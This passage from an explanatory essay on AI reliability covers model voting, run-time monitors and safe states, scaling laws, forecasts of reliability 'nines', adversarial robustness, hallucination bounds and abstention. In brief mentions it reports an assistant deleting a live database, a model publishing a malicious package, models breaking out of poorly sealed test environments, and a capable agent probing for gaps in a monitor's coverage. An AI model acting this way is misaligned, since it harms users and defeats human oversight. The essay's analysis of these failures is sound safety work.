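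The system may still be a large improvement on a single cheap model, since even 4,000 errors per million is about a twelfth of 50,000. Disagreement between models also proved useful as a warning. In one example, the models split on how serious a security problem was, which led to a human review. But the paper acknowledges that voting can't correct an error that all the models share, and such errors set the limit on reliability.

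### Letting a simple program overrule a learned one

Voting works only if most of the models are right, whereas *run-time assurance* works even when the learned system is wrong, provided that a simpler program can stop it in time. The learned controller operates the machine in normal conditions. A monitor with fixed rules, short enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods, checks whether the machine is approaching a dangerous state. If it is, a simple backup controller takes over and brings the machine to a safe state.

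Engineers built related systems long before they used neural networks. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnects the system that moves the wing flaps and slats, and the aircraft can still land by backup procedures. In both cases, the system doesn't have to work out which program is right, because there is something safe to do when they differ. (If both programs make the same mistake, they agree, and nothing stops them.)

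For a self-driving delivery vehicle, the safe state might be standing still. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 10 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres. A monitor that brakes whenever a stationary object ahead is within 15 metres can prevent a collision with it, whatever the learned controller has planned. At 20 metres per second, the monitor has to act at 50 metres. A monitor that recognises the danger at 40 metres is right but too late.

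The failure rate of the whole system is roughly

harm per hour = r × q + u,

where r is how often per hour the learned controller needs to be overruled, q is the probability that the monitor or the backup then fails, and u is the hourly rate of harms that the monitor's rules or sensors don't cover. If the controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails once in 10,000 demands, the first term is 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is four nines better than the controller alone, and engineers know how to build simple devices that reliable. But if dangers that the monitor can't detect cause harm at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the total is also about 10⁻⁵, and a better monitor for the other dangers won't change it.

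The vehicle's monitor, for example, needs the positions of objects. If it gets them from the same neural network as the controller, both fail when that network misses a pedestrian. A separate sensor reduces that risk.

### Which AI tasks have a safe state?

A monitor needs a safe state that the system can reach in time and a rule for when to switch to it. Few AI tasks clearly have both.

| Task | Safe state | Can a fixed rule tell when it is needed? |
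|---|---|---|
| Slow delivery robot | Standing still | Mostly, from the distance to the nearest object |
| Car in traffic | Stopped out of the way | Partly, because some dangers depend on what other people will do |
| Aircraft in flight | Steady flight under a simpler controller or the crew | For limits such as speed and bank angle, but not for every danger |
| Coding agent | Action blocked or undone | Yes for forbidden files and connections, but not for subtly bad code |
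| Chatbot asked about weapons | Refusal | Rarely, because the same request has countless wordings |
| Medical or engineering advice | Referral to an expert | Rarely, because wrong advice can look exactly like right advice |

A chatbot has a better safe state than an aircraft because it can always refuse. But refusing everything would make it useless, so it has to refuse only when a question is dangerous. No short list of rules covers every dangerous question, so companies have to rely on learned classifiers.

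Reaching a safe state can also cause trouble when many copies do it together, as Waymo's stopped cars did during San Francisco's power cut.

For AI agents, developers can often create a safe state by making actions reversible. They can keep old versions of files, copy a database before an agent changes it, or hold payments for a day. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, and checks during the delay catch 99% of the wrong ones, only one payment in 100,000 is wrong and still goes through. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database, which would have mattered much less with a recent copy that the assistant couldn't reach.

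Being able to undo actions helps only if someone notices the error in time, and some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password or giving out a recipe for a nerve agent. Deleting the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published wouldn't have helped the systems that had already run it. Developers can require human approval for actions like these, but with thousands of agents at work, they have to keep the list of actions that need approval short or people will approve requests without reading them.

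Fixed rules are most useful where they limit an agent's access. A rule that blocks all outside connections can be applied without judging whether a particular connection is dangerous. But somebody has to enforce it correctly, and the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were possible because their test environments weren't properly sealed off.

Unlike a worn bearing, a capable agent can also look for gaps in the monitor's coverage. If it pursues a goal that the rules forbid, its attempts will concentrate on whatever the monitor misses, and q can rise towards 1, as it does for a filter whose jailbreak has become public. An agent that runs a company could even do serious harm through hires, contracts and payments that are each permitted, and no fixed rule determines at which of them the monitor should have intervened.

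## Do larger models and more training bring very high reliability?

Filters, votes and monitors all work better when the learned system inside them fails less often. Companies have made language models fail less often mainly by training larger ones on more data and, more recently, by giving them more practice at solving problems. How long this would take to produce nine nines, if it can at all, depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as models grow and training increases. The answer ranges from less than a decade to never, depending on the assumptions.

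### What each nine costs

Researchers summarise the returns to training with *scaling laws*. In the simplest kind, the error E falls as a power of the computing C used for training:

E ∝ C^(−a).

If error falls in proportion to computing raised to the power −a, each further nine of reliability takes 10^(1/a) times as much computing, because it cuts the error to a tenth. That factor is 100 if a is 0.5 and ten billion if a is 0.1. In the second case, going from two nines to nine nines would take 10⁷⁰ times as much computing.

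Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use this calculation to argue that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science. They take their exponents from a 2020 OpenAI study, which found about 0.095 for training data, 0.075 for the number of parameters and 0.05 for computing. With an exponent of 0.05, one more nine takes 10²⁰ times as much computing. By comparison, Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by random sampling, has an exponent of 0.5, which scientists already find slow. Coveney and Succi suspect that a network's ability to learn complicated patterns also gives its outputs *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are too common to average out quickly.

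But these exponents describe *prediction loss*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Much of this loss doesn't reflect failure. After "she poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are fine, so even a perfect model has some loss. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. If sums make up one word in a million, a model could go from getting every sum wrong to getting every sum right while its average loss fell by a few millionths. Coveney and Succi concede part of this by calling loss a "pseudo-metric" and accepting that slightly wrong predictions often don't matter, and they exclude reasoning models from their argument.

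Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply to critics who say that the 2020 exponents are too small because they were calculated without subtracting the loss that no model can remove. With this floor subtracted, the remaining loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3. Succi and colleagues point out that the floor comes to dominate the loss as models grow. If it is 1% of the starting loss, it makes up most of the total after roughly a millionfold increase in scale, and the total then hardly falls.

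Their arithmetic is right, but it counts the floor as error. If the floor consists of choices where either word would be acceptable, such as "tea" or "coffee", an engineer cares only about the loss above it. Even with an exponent of 1/3, cutting that loss to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much data, which together require about a million times as much computing.

Measured task failure has fallen much faster than either exponent suggests. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview about a year later. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, as in Ord's simple model, its failure rate per minute fell by a factor of about 16 or more. With an exponent of 0.1, that drop would have required 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, times as much computing, far more than any company added.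 Much of the gain probably came from better training methods rather than scale, so it doesn't refute the 2020 exponents, but it shows that they poorly predict how often current agents fail, at least while failures are still common.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

The same simple model gives a very optimistic forecast. On tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon h, an agent's failure rate is about 0.69 × t/h, where t is the length of the task, so the rate halves whenever the horizon doubles. AISI and Anthropic both estimate that horizons now double about every four months. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings, so an agent would gain one nine of reliability (for example, going from 99% to 99.9%) on any fixed short task about every 13 months.

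An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails on 4.2% of one-hour tasks. To fail on only one in a billion, it would need a horizon of about 690 million hours, which is 25.4 doublings away, or about eight and a half years. Counting from early 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, agents would reach that horizon in late 2034.

A horizon of 690 million hours is about 350,000 working years, or the careers of ten thousand people. The forecast therefore assumes an agent that succeeds half the time on a project of that length. Agents might become extremely reliable on one-hour tasks without being able to complete such a project, but then the trend in horizons would no longer be a reason to expect that reliability.

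The forecast also depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and other curves fit METR's data about as well. The table compares the three curves used earlier, starting from a horizon of exactly 16 hours. Seven months is METR's estimate of the doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

| Curve | Failures on one-hour tasks at the start | Time per nine, 4-month doubling | Time to reach 10⁻⁹, 4-month doubling | Time to reach 10⁻⁹, 7-month doubling |
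|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 4.2% | 13 months | 8.5 years | 15 years |
| Log-logistic | 8.8% | 16 months | 10.5 years | 18 years |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 12% | 22 months | 15 years | 26 years |

A gradual slowdown would matter even more. If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the time needed rises from 8.5 years to 34.

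Every row also depends on the assumption that all kinds of failure become rarer at the same rate. Suppose one task in a thousand depends on a skill that training doesn't improve, such as using a program with no documentation. The failure rate then stalls near 10⁻³, however good the agent becomes at everything else.

A few hard problems can keep a model's average failure rate high even when it gets many attempts at each problem. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that 30 attempts all fail is below one in a billion. But researchers have found that the failure rate averaged over many problems falls only as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to a small share of problems that the model almost never solves. For example, if the chance of success per attempt is spread evenly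 between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1), so reaching one in a billion takes about a billion attempts instead of 30. More training isn't the same as more attempts, but it could produce the same pattern if models improve quickly on common problems and slowly on rare ones.

Flawed benchmarks can understate or overstate gains in reliability. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's tasks have wrong answer keys, and a model's real failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The measured rate falls only from about 3% to 2.1%, so a tenfold reduction in failures looks like a reduction of less than a third. If a benchmark accepts some bad work, such as code that passes its tests but breaks in use, the measured rate can fall to zero while users still run into failures.

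### The march of nines

Driverless cars offer a longer record of attempts to make a learned system more reliable. Andrej Karpathy, who directed AI at Tesla, called the effort a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work" (quoted in a Hacker News discussion, ctoth's *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*). He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

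That is 20 to 30 months per nine. At this pace, a system with one nine would need 13 to 20 years to reach nine nines, which is close to the slower forecasts in the table. The match may be a coincidence. Karpathy was speaking from memory and didn't say whether he meant nines per mile, per trip or per decision.

Reaching high reliability takes much less work if each nine requires a constant amount than under a power law, in which each nine multiplies the total. But if resources grow exponentially, a power law also adds nines at a steady rate, so the two look alike over time. If computing quadruples every year, an exponent of 0.5 gives one more nine every 3.3 years, and an exponent of 0.1 gives one every 17 years. For computing alone to add a nine every 13 months, the exponent would have to be about 1.5.

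Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, agrees on his blog The Technium that each nine takes about the same effort, but he thinks each needs a new kind of effort, not just more of what worked before. A company that wants to raise its uptime from 99.9% to 99.99% needs more redundancy, new monitoring and a different organisation. If he is right, a smooth trend in past failure rates may result from separate inventions, and nobody can schedule the next one. Waymo's record fits this view, since its cars rely on costly sensors and remote staff as well as better networks.

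In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) also doubts that current methods will be enough. He argues that language models' benchmark scores keep rising without matching gains in real-world reliability. He wants the U.S. government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on *neuro-symbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. The Princeton results partly support his claim about reliability. But Waymo's low injury rate is evidence that systems built around neural networks can become quite reliable on real streets, even without a guarantee.

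### Does robustness grow with capability?

Larger models might also be harder to attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two families of open models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, then added short strings of words chosen to change the models' answers.

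Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, an attack that used the model's gradients succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. All the models in that family classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so their accuracy was a poor guide to how well they would resist an attack.

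Howe and colleagues then used *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model, train it on the attacks and repeat. Larger models learned from fewer examples but used more computing. Attackers had the advantage at every model size. When both sides doubled their computing, attacks succeeded more often. The exact relationship varied, but if the computing an attacker needs rose as the square root of the defender's, using 100 times as much computing on defence would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

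The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from fairly small models. They also measured the compute needed for attacks to succeed 2% of the time, when the defences were stopping 98% of attacks, which is less than two nines (99%).

Reasoning for longer before answering may help more than making the model larger. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two early reasoning models use more computation on each answer, without training them against adversarial attacks. In many of the tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell towards zero. The method worked less well when it was unclear whether the rules forbade a request, because thinking longer doesn't resolve that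 ambiguity. Even if no attack succeeds in a few hundred attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%.

Evidence from commercial models suggests that capability alone contributes little to robustness. AISI found only a weak correlation between the two (R² = 0.097). Davies's team found clearer evidence by attacking a single model on different subjects. Jailbreaking it took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the 30-fold difference must come mostly from the extra work its developer put into preventing biological misuse.

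### Errors that scale can't remove

Some errors would remain even in a model with unlimited training, because the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a *reliability ceiling* for each task,

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the input X, and I(X; Y) is the amount of that uncertainty that the input removes. R* is 1 if the input determines the output completely. No model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size or design.

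R* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the answer that the input removes, so it differs from a success rate. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and the best possible prediction from the input is right 99% of the time. The input then leaves about 0.08 of the original one bit of uncertainty, so R* is about 0.92.

Majumdar divides the gap between the ceiling and 1 into a part that more information would close and a part that nothing would close. A diagnosis may need another test, and a program may need a clearer specification, but people will always disagree about the best poem. Formal proofs, arithmetic and completely specified programs have no gap. This is encouraging for safety engineering, because the outcomes engineers most want to prevent, such as a collision or a deleted database, are mostly matters of fact rather than taste. But we can't infer from a ceiling of 1 whether a model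 will reach it or how much training that would take.

Majumdar illustrates the theory by comparing the best scores on public benchmarks. Among benchmarks where progress has stalled, the top scores are nearly perfect in mathematics but mostly well below the maximum in writing. That fits the theory, but wrong answer keys and inconsistent graders would also make scores stall.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a limit for a more familiar problem, in which a model states a falsehood with confidence. They compare generating an answer with a simpler task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Half the test answers are valid and half are random errors, and the model classifies an answer as valid if it gives that answer more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it generates answers is then

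error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. For someone's birthday, E is 364 and V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know"), so V/E is tiny. If a model can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, it misclassifies up to half of the test answers, and the bound approaches 100%.

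For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound implies that a model's error rate after basic training on text should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Alan Turing used similar reasoning to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed, since many items seen only once imply many more not seen at all. A larger collection of text repeats some of these facts but also adds new ones.

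The theorem does not make falsehoods inevitable, although an earlier version, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), led some people to think they were. The bound rules out an error rate of zero only when δ is small, as it usually is after basic training, because the model has learned to imitate the text. Later training can make δ large by teaching the model to say "I don't know" much more often than the text does. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does simple sums, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, therefore argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that false answers are avoidable.

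### What abstaining costs

Developers have had little reason to train models to abstain when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

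They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models, using 4,326 questions. Each model answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced both wrong and right answers for every model. It also can't catch an error that a model makes every time.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. At nine nines (t = 0.999999999) it is about a billion points, so one grading mistake could cancel out about a billion correct answers. The model's confidence estimates would also need to be accurate to nine nines, and nobody has a practical way of checking that.

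Other researchers are changing the training itself. In 2026, Jha and colleagues published a method that rewards models for knowing when not to answer, and Zong and colleagues published one that encourages models to abstain when their confidence is low. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines a learned policy for abstaining with calibrated selection of answers. These methods are promising for everyday errors, but their value for rare ones depends on whether a model's confidence is low in exactly the cases where it is about to fail. For most models in the Princeton study, confidence on the airline tasks gave almost no indication of whether they would fail.

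Even a model that can perfectly estimate its chance of being right on each question may have to abstain often to be very reliable. Suppose it is 99.99% likely to be right on 90% of questions, 99% likely on another 9%, and 60% likely on the last 1%. If it answers everything, it is wrong about once in 200 questions. Abstaining on the hardest 1% reduces this to about one in 1,000 answers, and abstaining on the hardest 10% reduces it to one in 10,000. It can't reduce its error rate tenfold again without also refusing some of the easiest 90%.

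Real classifiers may have to abstain on many inputs to keep their error rate low. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, that a network's error rate on ImageNet was at most 2% on the images it answered, but it had to abstain on about 40% of the images. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

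Someone also has to handle the questions the model declines. In the example above, suppose a person takes over the hardest 10% of questions and gets 1% of them wrong. The person then makes about ten times as many errors as the model, so the whole service is wrong about once in 900 questions. That is roughly three nines, although the model reaches four nines on the questions it answers. The total is the same if the model hands over only the hardest 1%, because the person is no more accurate than the model on the other 9%.

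Some systems have to act whether they are sure or not. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for a forced choice among C options, exactly one of which is right:

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × (lowest misclassification rate that the type of model can achieve).

Their example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are the same in both sentences, so the model must be wrong at least half the time. A modern model uses the whole sentence, so it can match the ending to "She" or "He". The bound therefore depends on the type of model, and a better type can lower it.

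The failure rate can't fall to zero if the information needed to decide correctly is missing altogether. Suppose that once in 10,000 approaches, a car's sensors can't distinguish a person from a shadow, and that half of these shapes are people. The car can avoid hitting anyone by braking every time this happens, but it will then stop unnecessarily once in 20,000 approaches. A doctor choosing between two drugs may have no such safe option if each drug cures one disease and kills patients who have the other. If one case in 10,000 is equally likely to be either disease, nobody can get the failure rate below one in 20,000 without another test.
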